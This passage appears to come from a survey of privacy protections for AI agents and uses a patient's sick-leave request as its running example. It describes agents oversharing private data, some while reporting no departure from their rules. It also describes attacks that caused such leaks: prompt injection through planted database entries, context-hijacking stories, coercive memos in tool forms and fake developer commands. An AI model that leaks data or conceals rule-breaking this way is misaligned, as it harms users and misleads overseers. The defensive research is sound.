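FIDES and CaMeL can enforce a rule about who may read data only if the data is labelled with the right readers. Costa and colleagues assume that labels come with the data or that software can infer them. For AgentDojo, they treated an email's sender and recipients as its readers, but acknowledge that people may have shared it more widely. This works for the hospital's email, but a scan of the same letter in Ana's documents folder has no recipients. If the software labels the folder as readable by anyone, the diagnosis can go to Ms Keller without breaking any rule. If it labels the folder as readable only by Ana, the assistant cannot file her claim.

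Costa and colleagues suggest giving data default labels and letting other software adjust them, for example by marking a document as trusted after a detector finds no prompt injection. They warn that relying on detectors can weaken the guarantee, because a detector can be wrong. CaMeL's developers say one of its limitations is that people must write and maintain policies. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and says he struggles with such policies himself, so it seems unrealistic to expect Ana to write them.

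Another practical problem is that CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the tool call. Ana's assistant might file the claim and fill in the leave form before finding that it may not send the email. CaMeLoT addresses this by examining the whole program first. It converts the program into a diagram of every path execution could take, and a standard verification tool checks each path against rules about order and origin. One rule might be that no email goes to the employer until Ana has approved the draft. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the program before any tool runs.

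This advance check can reject safe programs because CaMeLoT simplifies loops. It also does not cover rules about permitted readers, which CaMeL checks during execution, so the advance check would miss the problem with Ms Keller.

### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

Ana's assistant may use several agents, and the protection can fail between them even if each one runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents: an orchestrator, one that read a database and one that sent notifications. The user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A planted entry in the database contained an instruction to send the same data to an outside email address.

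The database agent and the orchestrator correctly treated the entry as data that could not change their programs. The orchestrator then put the summary into its instruction to the notification agent. That agent treated the entire instruction as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted text and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering. Compacting a conversation has the same effect when it loses track of who wrote what, because text from a document is then mistaken for the user's words.

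They also prove that, under mild assumptions, any team of two or more such agents violates control-flow integrity if one of its tools returns untrusted data. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the tags travel with the data. On MultiAgentDojo, an extension of AgentDojo to teams, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and in none with multi-CaMeL. The team completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

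These tests used no policies on who may read what, so they measured only whether attackers could change the agents' actions. For Ana, the tags would matter more than the separate channels. If the claims subagent's report still carries the hospital letter's list of permitted readers when it reaches the letter-writing subagent, a policy can block the report from going to Ms Keller.

### A branch can reveal a secret without copying it

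FIDES doesn't aim to stop every leak. Its guarantee is called explicit secrecy, and a comparison of two cases shows what it covers. In one case the hospital's letter diagnoses lymphoma, in the other a broken leg, and all public data are the same. Let *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> be the stored data in the two cases, and let *g* be the effect of one particular sequence of tool calls. Explicit secrecy requires that

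if *d*<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> *d*<sub>2</sub>, then *g*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) =<sub>L</sub> *g*(*d*<sub>2</sub>),

where =<sub>L</sub> means that the public parts are equal. The same tool calls must therefore produce the same public results whatever the diagnosis is.

But the agent may choose different tool calls in the two cases, and the definition doesn't cover that difference. Suppose the planner inspects the hospital's letter and then opens a page on the employer's website, either "Short absences" or "Returning to work after cancer treatment". The software allows this because opening a page is not a consequential action. The website logs the visit, and an employer who reads the log can guess the lymphoma, even though nobody copied the word anywhere. As with a subagent's possible answers, the more sequences of calls an observer can tell apart, the more the agent's choice can reveal.

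Programs in CaMeL can leak in a similar way. Suppose a program sets the type of leave to "short" and changes it to "long" if the hospital's letter mentions chemotherapy. For a patient with a broken leg, the interpreter never runs the line that changes it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a theoretical study of information flow in agents, points out that CaMeL adds no mark to a value when it skips an assignment that would have changed it. The word "short" can therefore go to the employer unmarked, although it depends on the letter and shows that the patient is not having chemotherapy.

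Such branches become more common as agents take on less predictable work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model writes the whole program without seeing the screen, so it includes loops and branches for what might appear. A quarantined model then reads each screenshot, and its reading determines which branch runs. A separate check stops the program if it detects an attack, but a branch that depends on a secret can leak it without an attack.

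Costa and colleagues reply that closing this gap would make agents nearly useless. The stronger guarantee, non-interference, requires everything an outsider can observe to be independent of the secret, which is close to the unexposed-agent standard. To enforce it, the software would have to forbid almost every publicly visible action after the agent had used any tool that might read something secret. Once Ana's assistant had opened the hospital's letter, it could no longer email her employer, even to ask for a day off to move house. Earlier systems also settled for explicit secrecy, including TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones. Costa and colleagues also leave out what an observer could learn from the timing of the agent's actions or the length of its network messages.

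*The LLMbda Calculus* objects that deliberate gaps in tracking make a system hard to audit, because a reviewer has to work out what each gap lets through. For Ana, how much the gap lets through depends mainly on whether the planner inspects the letter. If it never does, its choice of actions can't depend on the diagnosis, and the website's log will contain only the pages that her request led the planner to open.

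## Passing on only what a task needs: AirGapAgent

Labels let software enforce a decision about who may read what, but somebody has to make that decision. Nothing in the hospital's letter marks the dates as suitable for Ms Keller and the diagnosis as private. In AirGapAgent, a design by Google researchers, a language model selects the facts a task needs before the agent contacts anyone. The design takes its standard for what to share from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy.

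### Privacy as appropriate flow

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory of contextual integrity in a 2004 law review article and later in a book. In this theory, information flows appropriately if it follows the norms of the setting, so a patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor loses no privacy. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016) explains that the theory does not define privacy as secrecy or as control over one's data.

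A norm of this kind has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the condition of transfer, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. The condition covers matters such as consent and permitted uses, according to *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025). Ana's two tasks differ in three of the five:

| Parameter | Insurance claim | Letter to the employer |
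|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ana, through her assistant | Ana, through her assistant |
| Recipient | Her health insurer | Ms Keller, as her manager |
| Subject | Ana | Ana |
| Type of information | Diagnosis and treatment | Dates of absence |
| Condition of transfer | Only for deciding the claim | Only for arranging the leave |

A change in one parameter can make an appropriate flow inappropriate. If the insurer forwarded the claim to Ms Keller, it would break the condition under which Ana shared the diagnosis. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) adds that a norm has to describe people by their roles. Ms Keller may also be Ana's friend, and Ana may tell her about the lymphoma over dinner, but the letter is addressed to her as a manager. A label that lists permitted readers by name doesn't distinguish between these roles.

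The theory requires someone to know the norms, and research on language models often simplifies this part. *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025) objects that many such projects examine only one or two parameters, for example by protecting fixed types of information or treating consent as sufficient. AirGapAgent also simplifies the theory. Its condition of transfer is always that the other party has asked for the information, and it replaces social norms with a one-sentence directive, by default to share what is necessary to achieve the goal.

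### How AirGapAgent works

Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) designed AirGapAgent to resist an attack they call context hijacking, in which the other party to a conversation invents circumstances that would make disclosure reasonable. In their example, a restaurant taking a booking claims that aliens have invaded and will attack the Earth unless the assistant reveals the user's age. One model reasoned that revealing the age was a small concession and complied. An employer's chatbot could more plausibly tell Ana's assistant that the fire safety officer needs to know about any serious illness.

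AirGapAgent uses two models, and only one of them talks to outsiders:

1. Ana states the task. The system trusts her description of it.
2. A model called the minimiser receives the task and all her data. It decides for each field, such as "age" or "medications", whether the task calls for revealing it, gives a short reason, and then outputs the permitted fields.
3. A second model receives the task and those fields, and answers the other party's questions.

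Let *t* be the task, *U* the user's data and *q* a question from the other party. An ordinary agent computes its answer as *A*(*q*, *t*, *U*). AirGapAgent computes

*A*(*q*, *t*, *M*(*t*, *U*)),

where *M* is the minimiser. The question *q* is not an input to *M*, so no story about aliens or fire safety can change the selection. The story may still fool the second model, but that model can give away only the fields it has.

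### An early test

To test the design, Bagdasarian and colleagues generated 20 invented people with 26 fields of data each, and wrote eight tasks, such as booking a table or answering questions before a doctor's appointment. Gemini Ultra, Google's strongest model at the time, labelled each field as appropriate or inappropriate for each task, and the researchers checked the labels. The other party then asked for one field in a single question, either plainly or with a hijacking story. On an easier subset with 20 fields and six tasks, the results were:

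| Model | Inappropriate fields withheld under attack, one model | The same with AirGapAgent | Appropriate fields supplied without attack, one model | The same with AirGapAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45.2% | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.6% | 92.0% | 74.1% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4 | 31.4% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral Large | 34.8% | 90.9% | 87.1% | 83.2% |

These were multiple-choice questions. When Gemini Ultra answered the full set in its own words, protection under attack was 84.2% with the separation and 31.3% without it.

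All four models date from 2023 or early 2024, and newer ones would probably resist the attack about aliens. The separation helps either way, because a model can't disclose a field it never received. The minimiser's accuracy is less certain. Gemini Ultra had produced the labels, which favoured it as a minimiser, and some of them were odd, such as one that marked holiday preferences as appropriate for a job interview. The data was also already divided into fields. A minimiser can drop a field called "physical health", but the hospital's letter is prose, and the dates and the diagnosis may be in the same sentence.

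Fields that the minimiser shares can also reveal information it withholds. Bagdasarian and colleagues note that an email address containing a person's full name lets others guess the name and often the gender. Ana's free dates could similarly reveal her treatment schedule.

### How newer models fare

Newer models still overshare when they have all the data in one context. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office and personal tasks in applications such as email, calendars and WhatsApp. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asked for an update on a candidate to send to an engineering manager. The agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, included a note about the candidate's criminal record, which the manager was not authorised to receive.

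| Agent | Tasks with a leak in one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates don't measure how often agents leak in everyday use. The researchers had a model reword ordinary requests to invite thoroughness, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing or the source's exact wording, and then kept only the tasks on which a trial agent had leaked. They also gave the agents no privacy rules. The comparisons between agents are more informative. The same model leaked about 8 to 11 percentage points more in one harness than in another. Every agent completed more than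 93% of the tasks, so being good at the tasks did not keep agents from leaking.

Agents protected obviously sensitive information better than information that is sensitive only in context. They leaked credit card details in 17.1% of cases and personal preferences in 84.7%. Medical records were also among the better-protected data, so agents would be less likely to leak the word "lymphoma". But the calendar, which in Ana's case includes her hospital visits, had the highest average leakage rate of any source.

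A test with less selection gives lower rates for single tasks. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) introduces PrivacyBench, which has 986 sequences of about six tasks each. New emails and appointments arrive between tasks, and each sensitive fact has a hidden list of people who may know it. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, avoided leaks in 68.1% to 89.5% of single tasks, but in only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences. Small risks add up quickly. If 89.5% of tasks are leak-free and the tasks are independent, about 51% (0.895<sup>6</sup>) of six-task sequences will be leak-free.

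Adding an instruction to preserve privacy changed the share of clean tasks by at most 3.2 percentage points in the three models tested with it, and it lowered the share for Gemini 3.8 Flash. At least 85% of the leaks occurred on tasks that the agent completed successfully, so Ana would get her leave and have no reason to look for a problem.

### Secrets in the blanks of a form

Agents can also disclose information through the inputs to a tool call. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, studied what happens when a document claims that a tool needs private data. The agent had to draft a neutral product offer for an invented customer, whose age, gender, income bracket and occupation were in its context. The offer required none of these details, but the tool's form had fields for them.

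The researchers tested six levels of pressure to fill in the blanks. At the lowest level, the form was simply there. At higher levels, a planted memo claimed that the data was mandatory, warned that the launch would fail without it, and finally claimed that a compliance lead had overridden the privacy rules. The researchers combined each level with four versions of the privacy policy and ran every combination once on each of five models, for a total of 120 sessions. They counted a session as a leak if at least one of the four values appeared in the arguments.

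| Privacy policy in the agent's instructions | Sessions with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 66.7% |
| Share as little as possible | 60.0% |
| Don't send these four fields | 46.7% |
| Don't send them for this purpose and destination, whatever a memo says | 26.7% |

Sessions that leaked disclosed an average of 3.25 of the four values. Under the strictest policy, the two DeepSeek V4 models never leaked, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in four of six sessions. Overall leak rates ranged from 20.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75.0% for Sonnet 4.6. Haiku's rate makes it look safer than it was, because only 14 of its 24 replies contained a readable tool call, and five of those 14 (36%) leaked.

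With one artificial task and one session per combination, the study can't rank the models reliably. The researchers also captured the calls before anything left the machine, so they measured what the agents tried to send. Still, Ana could easily face the same situation. Her employer's leave form may have a blank for "medical grounds" and a note that the personnel department rejects incomplete forms.

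Reading the agent's accompanying messages would not have been enough to catch the leaks. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions and in none of them described this as an exception to the rules. Dong and colleagues therefore propose a monitor, built as ordinary software, that compares a tool call's arguments with the protected values before the tool runs. It blocks a value unless the rules allow it for that purpose, destination and field. In a small check on prepared calls, it blocked all 21 forbidden calls and allowed all three permitted ones. The monitor recognises only exact copies and conversions that a developer has registered in advance, so it would stop "lymphoma" but not an indirect clue such as a mention of crowded rooms.

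They also tested whether income could influence the agent's output without being copied into it, by changing only the customer's income and checking whether the agent offered a different product tier. The tier never changed in the 60 calls where the policy forbade using income, and it followed income in all 30 calls where the policy allowed it. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only two models and one choice from a short list, which leaves much less room for influence than a letter does.

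A minimiser could have prevented these leaks by removing all four fields before the agent read the memo. It would help less if one agent handled both the claim and the leave form in the same context, because the claim needs the diagnosis.

### Replacing values before they leave the machine: SlotGuard

AirGapAgent protects Ana from the people her assistant deals with, but its minimiser reads all her data. If that model runs on a company's servers, the company receives the data too. Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, address this by placing a program on the user's machine between the agent and the model provider:

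1. Before the harness sends any text, SlotGuard searches it for sensitive values such as file paths, email addresses, names and passwords.
2. It replaces most of them with typed references. The path `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`, so the model can still tell that it is a PDF in a legal folder. It replaces a password or access key with a made-up one in the same format.
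3. It stores the matches in a table on the user's machine and reuses the same reference whenever a value comes up again in the session.
4. When the model calls a tool, SlotGuard checks that each reference is in the table and valid for that use, then puts the real value back.

Keeping the shape of the data makes a large difference to task success. With ordinary redaction, which replaces a path with a word such as "PATH", each of the four models tested completed only 2.5% of 200 file-handling tasks. They did much better with SlotGuard:

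| Model | SlotGuard | Original text | Typed placeholders in the style of an existing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.0% | 100.0% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 93.5% | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.5% | 100.0% | 38.5% |

SlotGuard reduced performance by 0 to 10.5 percentage points. It removed all 20,814 sensitive characters the researchers had marked in a collection of file paths, and none of 852 planted passwords and keys leaked. These collections were artificial, and the researchers already knew which values were sensitive. In real documents, any sensitive value that the search misses goes to the provider. Xia and Park also warn that formats, repeated references and the surrounding text can still reveal information.

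For Ana, a similar program could replace "lymphoma" with `[DIAGNOSIS_1]`, and the provider's model could fill in the claim without receiving the word. But SlotGuard's developers built it for file paths and passwords. The rest of a hospital's letter would still mention chemotherapy. SlotGuard also doesn't check who will receive a restored value. If the model put `[DIAGNOSIS_1]` in the letter to Ms Keller, the program might restore "lymphoma" before sending the letter.

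### When the need is unclear

The main objection to choosing the facts in advance is that people often find out what a task needs only by doing it. Suppose the minimiser passes on only the dates, and Ms Keller replies that she can't approve the leave without knowing whether the illness is work-related. The assistant can't answer her, because it doesn't have that information. The minimiser would have had to pass on most of the hospital's letter to cover every such question.

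A vague task description can greatly weaken AirGapAgent's protection. When Bagdasarian and colleagues replaced specific tasks with their general area, such as "health care" or "recommendations", average protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without hijacking by the other party. It fell from 95.7% to 50.0% for film suggestions but stayed at 100% for doctor's appointments. "Ask Ms Keller for sick leave from 2 November" is therefore a much safer request than "Sort things out at work".

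People also disagree about what a task needs, which limits how accurate a minimiser can be. When Guo and colleagues had a person review the rules in AgentCIScope, the reviewer agreed with 94.3% of the labels for protected information. Some of the disputed cases concerned whether a hotel should learn a guest's preferences, which might improve the service, and whether a bank manager should learn what a withdrawal is for.

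In practice, agents both leak sensitive information and leave out information the task needs. *CI-Work* (2026) introduces a benchmark for company agents. The nine models tested broke the privacy rules in 15.80% to 50.87% of cases, and those that conveyed more of the necessary information tended to leak more. The correlation was moderate (0.40), so some models balance the two better than others.

### Planning, asking and releasing in stages

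PrivacyFlow, the defence that Staab and colleagues tested on PrivacyBench, tries to work out more carefully what a task needs before the agent acts. A planning model searches the user's data, drafts a plan and notes for each fact where it came from, whom it concerns and what each recipient already knows. It then assesses what the recipients could infer. If a disclosure seems too risky, it tries to leave the fact out, make it less precise or mask it. If that doesn't work, it blocks the action or asks the user. For Ana, it might replace "every third Monday" with "some Mondays", or leave the Mondays out if the letter doesn't need them.

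With this planning, the number of tasks with a leak fell by between 53% and 80%, depending on the model. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of clean sequences rose from 52.9% to 75.1%. Its average score for completing tasks dropped only from 0.970 to 0.942, while DeepSeek V3.2's dropped from 0.902 to 0.716. With planning, Gemini 3.8 Flash also took 3.9 times as long and used 2.9 times as many tokens.

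Half of 200 leaks that Staab and colleagues examined came from sharing more detail than necessary, such as sending a full street address to someone who only had to confirm a postcode. Planning also caused 240 new task failures, mostly actions that left out necessary details or used wrong inputs. The model that carries out the plan receives the planner's list of approved facts only as guidance, whereas AirGapAgent gives its second model only the approved data.

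Asking the user can settle doubtful cases, but models differ enormously in how often they ask. A sequence passes in the following table if it has no leak and an average task score of at least 0.5:

| Model with PrivacyFlow | Steps on which it asks | Sequences passed without counting approvals | Sequences passed if an approved request counts as private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.1% | 75.1% | 76.4% |
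| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.3% | 67.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.4% | 69.9% | 98.2% |

GPT-5.4's 98.2% is less impressive than it looks, because it asked the user to approve nearly everything. The "user" was another language model, which agreed to most of what the agent proposed, and the scoring counted the disclosures it approved as acceptable. A real user might refuse more often, or approve without reading.

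Bagdasarian and colleagues propose a narrower kind of question, called request escalation. If the other party asks for a field that the minimiser withheld, the system asks the user, who can approve that field alone. Ana could tell Ms Keller that her illness isn't work-related without releasing the rest of her medical file. The researchers describe request escalation but did not test it. It also lets an attacker target the user, since a plausible story about fire safety might persuade Ana even if it could never reach the minimiser.

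Escalation could also let the assistant release information in stages. The assistant would first give only the start date, add the expected length if Ms Keller asked, and discuss working from home only when Ana was about to return. A manager who asked few questions would learn little, but Ms Keller's questions would influence what the assistant releases, which AirGapAgent was designed to prevent. To limit that influence, the harness could fix the order in advance and leave the diagnosis out of every stage, or require Ana's approval each time. Before each approval, Ana would have to consider everything Ms Keller already knew.

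## Deleting what an assistant has stored about a user

Suppose Ana is back at work after her leave and no longer wants her assistant to have any record of the lymphoma, so she deletes the conversation in which it filed the claim. The assistant may still be able to use the diagnosis if the software had already copied it out of that conversation. AirGapAgent and similar defences limit what goes into each letter, but they don't remove the diagnosis from storage.

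### How persistent memory works

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes persistent memory as a cycle of writing, retrieving and responding. The software writes entries about the user after each session and retrieves the relevant ones when the user makes a new request.

A stored entry can be the user's own words, a key fact that a model extracted from them, or a one-sentence summary of the session. Summaries are often stored alongside the originals. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares several memory designs. In one, called Generative Agents, a model draws general conclusions from stored observations, which remain in the store. A simpler design keeps every item and has no way to delete any.

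To find relevant entries, the software uses an embedding model, which converts each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It compares the vector **a** of the new request with the vector **b** of each entry by their cosine similarity,

cos(**a**, **b**) = **a** · **b** / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖),

which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With invented numbers, a request for sick leave might score 0.6 against a note about Ana's chemotherapy and 0.1 against a note that she prefers aisle seats. The software passes the *k* highest-scoring entries to the model.

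A note's vector in the search index is a derived copy of the note. If the software deletes the note but leaves the vector, someone with access to the index can't read the note there, but could test a guess by computing the vector for "Ana has lymphoma" and checking how closely the two match.

Three of the ten memory systems in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) keep their memory as text in the model's context instead of relying on a search. If a sentence in that text mentions both Ana's treatment and her work schedule, removing the treatment means rewriting the sentence.

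### Ana's deletion, store by store

By the time Ana deletes the conversation, the diagnosis may be in eight places:

| Place | After Ana deletes the conversation | What would remove the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | It disappears from her history | The provider's later erasure of its own copy |
| A saved note, "Ana has lymphoma" | The note stays | Deleting the note |
| A summary of all her chats, with "at the hospital every third Monday" | The line stays until the software rewrites the summary | Editing the summary or rebuilding it from clean sources |
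| The search index | The vectors of the note and the summary stay | Deleting or recomputing the vectors |
| The completed claim form | A separately saved file stays | Deleting the file |
| The hospital's letter in her mailbox | The assistant can read it again | Deleting the letter or disconnecting the mailbox |
| The provider's logs and backups | Copies stay for a time | Expiry under the provider's rules |
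| The insurer's records | The claim stays | Deletion by the insurer |

If Ana deletes the saved note but keeps another chat in which she mentioned chemotherapy, the software may also write a new note from that chat. She has to delete the sources as well as the note, and she may not remember every source.

### Testing whether a deletion worked

Chen and colleagues measured how easily outsiders could extract a stored secret and how much of it survived deletion. They planted three secrets in each of 500 chat histories from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long-term conversations. Each secret was a random string, such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829", with about 5.6 billion possible values, so a model that produced it must have got it from memory.

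They then questioned the agent in three ways. They asked for the secret outright, asked what the agent remembered about the user, and sent a fake developer command to print the memory. The extraction rate is the share of planted secrets that appeared word for word in the replies:

AER = (1 / |*C*|) Σ<sub>*c* ∈ *C*</sub> **1**[*c* appears in the reply],

where *C* is the set of secrets and **1** equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

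When the memory contained only key facts instead of the user's own words, the average share of secrets revealed fell from 73% to 29% for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, and from 70% to 28% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. That is a reduction of about 60% for both models, while the share of correctly answered questions about the user dropped by only about 5 percentage points. The June 2026 version of *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* reported larger reductions, 76% for Gemma and 64% for GPT-4o-mini, but it used only 50 histories with one secret each. The July version, which used ten times as many histories, supersedes those figures.

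When memory was stored word for word, retrieving more entries (a higher *k*) helped both the user and the attacker. As *k* rose from 1 to 6, Gemma's share of correct answers rose from 46% to 66%, and its extraction rate from 47% to 90%. When memory was stored as key facts, *k* made almost no difference, because most of the secrets were no longer in the store. It mattered more with longer histories. On LoCoMo, a benchmark with 19 to 32 sessions per user, extraction from key facts rose from 20% to 34% as *k* increased, then levelled off.

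Ana should not expect a 60% reduction for her diagnosis, because a model that extracts key facts is more likely to keep an illness than a random string. The researchers' breakdown supports this. Gemma's recall of facts it could paraphrase was about the same with full text (44%) and key facts (43%), while its recall of exact strings fell from 40% with full text to 37% with key facts and 32% with one-sentence summaries.

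#### The Forgetting Residue Score

For deletion, Chen and colleagues define a Forgetting Residue Score (FRS). Let *M* be the memory, *c* the secret and *M*′ = forget(*M*, *c*, mode) the memory after a particular kind of deletion. The score for a layer *t* of the memory, either the original records or the summaries, is the expected extraction rate from that layer:

FRS<sub>*t*</sub> = E[AER<sub>*t*</sub>(*M*′, *c*)].

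The overall score is the higher of the two layers' scores. If a deletion leaves no secrets recoverable from the original records but 20% recoverable from the summaries, the score is 0.20. Averaging the two scores would give 0.10 and overstate how well the deletion worked, since an attacker needs only one surviving copy.

The table shows the scores, as percentages, for a memory that stores key facts:

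| Kind of deletion | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 20% |
| Remove the secret from the original text only | 21% | 22% |
| Clean the original and write new summaries from it | 0% | 0% |
| Purge the secret from every layer | 0% | 0% |
| Replace the secret with a redaction marker in every layer | 0% | 0% |

Deleting the secret only from the original made no measurable difference. A language model wrote these summaries, which is closer to how assistants work than the word-for-word copies in AfterDeleteBench.

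The results showing no leaks come from tests on only 50 histories, so the true leak rate could be as high as about 6%. In the June version, writing new summaries still left 11% of secrets recoverable with Gemma and 10% with GPT-4o-mini. The researchers attributed this to old summaries that the software had not fully removed first. Rewriting summaries is therefore safe only if no old ones remain.

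Purging and redaction scored the same but leave the memory in different states. Purging removes the secret, recomputes the vectors and deletes any entry left empty. Redaction replaces the secret with "[REDACTED]", so the rest of the entry stays readable and an administrator can see that something was deleted. The marker also reveals to the model that the user had something to hide. An agent that had never seen the secret would have no such marker in its memory, so redaction fails to match that agent's memory even when it removes every copy of the secret.

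Chen and colleagues included the marker partly to test whether a model would infer the missing text from the words around it. No model can guess a random string that way, but many could complete "Ana is having chemotherapy for [REDACTED] and needs to avoid crowded rooms." The purge as tested would also leave most of that sentence in place. To protect Ana, the software should delete the whole entry and any others that point to the illness. The test could not show whether a deletion had removed them all because, as the researchers acknowledge, it can't detect a paraphrase.

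### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini delete

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail. Deleting a chat doesn't delete a memory that ChatGPT saved separately. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* advises users who want to remove a fact to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which they first shared it, then check the memory summary, other chats, archived chats, files and connected apps for it. The summary doesn't list everything that ChatGPT can use, so checking it alone may miss the fact.

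A user can also select "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but deletes nothing. This is a form of instructed forgetting, and Ana could easily mistake it for deletion. Another option deletes the remembered information shown in the summary and turns memory off. Past chats stay, however, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if she turns memory on again.

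In Claude's older memory design, which a few organisations still use, Claude wrote a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours, so a deleted conversation dropped out of the summary within a day. Since Anthropic redesigned the feature in 2026, Claude has saved separate topics during the conversation, and these stay when the user deletes the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Users can read and delete each topic, which makes memories easier to inspect than before, but Ana has to delete both the conversation and the topics saved from it.

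Claude is less likely to have saved the diagnosis, because by default it does not store topics such as health or religion. If Ana turns on storage of sensitive topics, Claude notifies her each time it saves one, and turning the setting off removes the saved topics. This protection depends on Claude recognising a topic as sensitive, and a note that Ana is unavailable every third Monday might not look like health information. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* suggests using the shared memory to draft an update for the user's manager, which is similar to the task that worries Ana.

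If she used an account provided by her employer, the employer could obtain the diagnosis from the organisation's data exports, which include memory entries, even if no letter revealed it. The organisation can also turn memory off for everyone. In August 2026, Anthropic said that doing so deleted all entries immediately. By November, the entries stayed in storage, and members could not view or delete them while memory was off.

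Gemini comes closest to linking a memory with its source. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) tells users to delete a past chat if they want Gemini to stop using it for personalisation. Gemini keeps instructions that a user has asked it to save until the user deletes them separately. Changes in connected apps may take days to affect Gemini, such as when Ana deletes the hospital's email from Gmail. Deleting her Gemini activity does not delete data that Gemini has already passed to other apps.

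The companies' schedules for erasing the chats themselves, which OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* set out along with Google's notice, have important exceptions:

| Product | Usual schedule for personal accounts | Copies that may last longer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Erasure within 30 days after the user deletes a chat | Chats that OpenAI has already separated from the account, and data it must keep for security or legal reasons |
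| Claude | Erasure within 30 days after the user deletes a chat | Up to 2 years for chats flagged as policy violations, 5 years for feedback, and 5 years for de-identified training data if the user allowed training |
| Gemini | Automatic deletion after 18 months by default, or earlier if the user deletes a chat | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen |

Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so the user can't delete the reviewed chats. Removing Ana's name from the account data protects her less if the chat itself contains a letter to Ms Keller about her leave. Deleting a Claude chat keeps it out of future training but does not remove it from models Anthropic has already trained; that removal would require unlearning.

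All three companies offer temporary chats that do not create memories, and Ana could have used one for the claim. OpenAI may still keep a copy of such a chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and Google keeps one for 72 hours. These details come from the companies' own descriptions of their systems. Ana cannot verify that a deletion took place, whereas she might be able to with secure hardware.

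### Logs, backups and caches

The copies that Ana can't see are deleted on their own schedules. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, and its backups may hold a deleted library file for up to 30 additional days. For developers who build on Claude, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a 30-day limit for storing inputs and outputs, with exceptions for files the developer has chosen to store, separate agreements, enforcement of Anthropic's usage policy and legal duties. A company that builds an assistant on such a service may also keep its own logs.

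These copies don't normally affect the assistant's next letter, because the harness doesn't retrieve text from backups. But someone else could get access to them, for example through a security breach or a lawsuit. Deleted data can also return if the company restores a backup after a failure and doesn't repeat the deletions made since the backup was created.

With prompt caches, by contrast, the provider can reuse the cached results only when another prompt begins with exactly the same text. The cached results therefore give the model no information that isn't already in the new prompt, so they can't put "lymphoma" into a letter written in a clean context.

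A cache can still reveal information through timing, because a prompt whose opening is already in the cache gets a faster reply. If several customers shared one cache, a stranger could guess how Ana's prompt begins, send that text and measure the delay. A fast reply would suggest that someone had recently sent the same text. The stranger would also have to match everything before the diagnosis, which is nearly impossible for a free-form conversation but easier for a standard claim form where only the name and illness vary. A provider can prevent this by giving each customer a separate cache. Chen and colleagues did not test caches or leftover vectors, so their zeros apply only to text that the agent can produce from memory.

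### The right to erasure and the duty to keep records

If Ana lives in the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also entitles her to have an organisation erase her personal data without undue delay in certain cases. These include when the data is no longer necessary for its original purpose and when she withdraws the consent its use was based on. The right covers personal data in any form, so it applies to a summary or saved topic about Ana's illness as well as to the original chat.

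The right has exceptions. An organisation may keep data that it needs to comply with a duty under EU or national law, or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. Ana's insurer could therefore refuse to erase a claim that the law requires it to keep, even after her assistant's provider has erased every copy it held.

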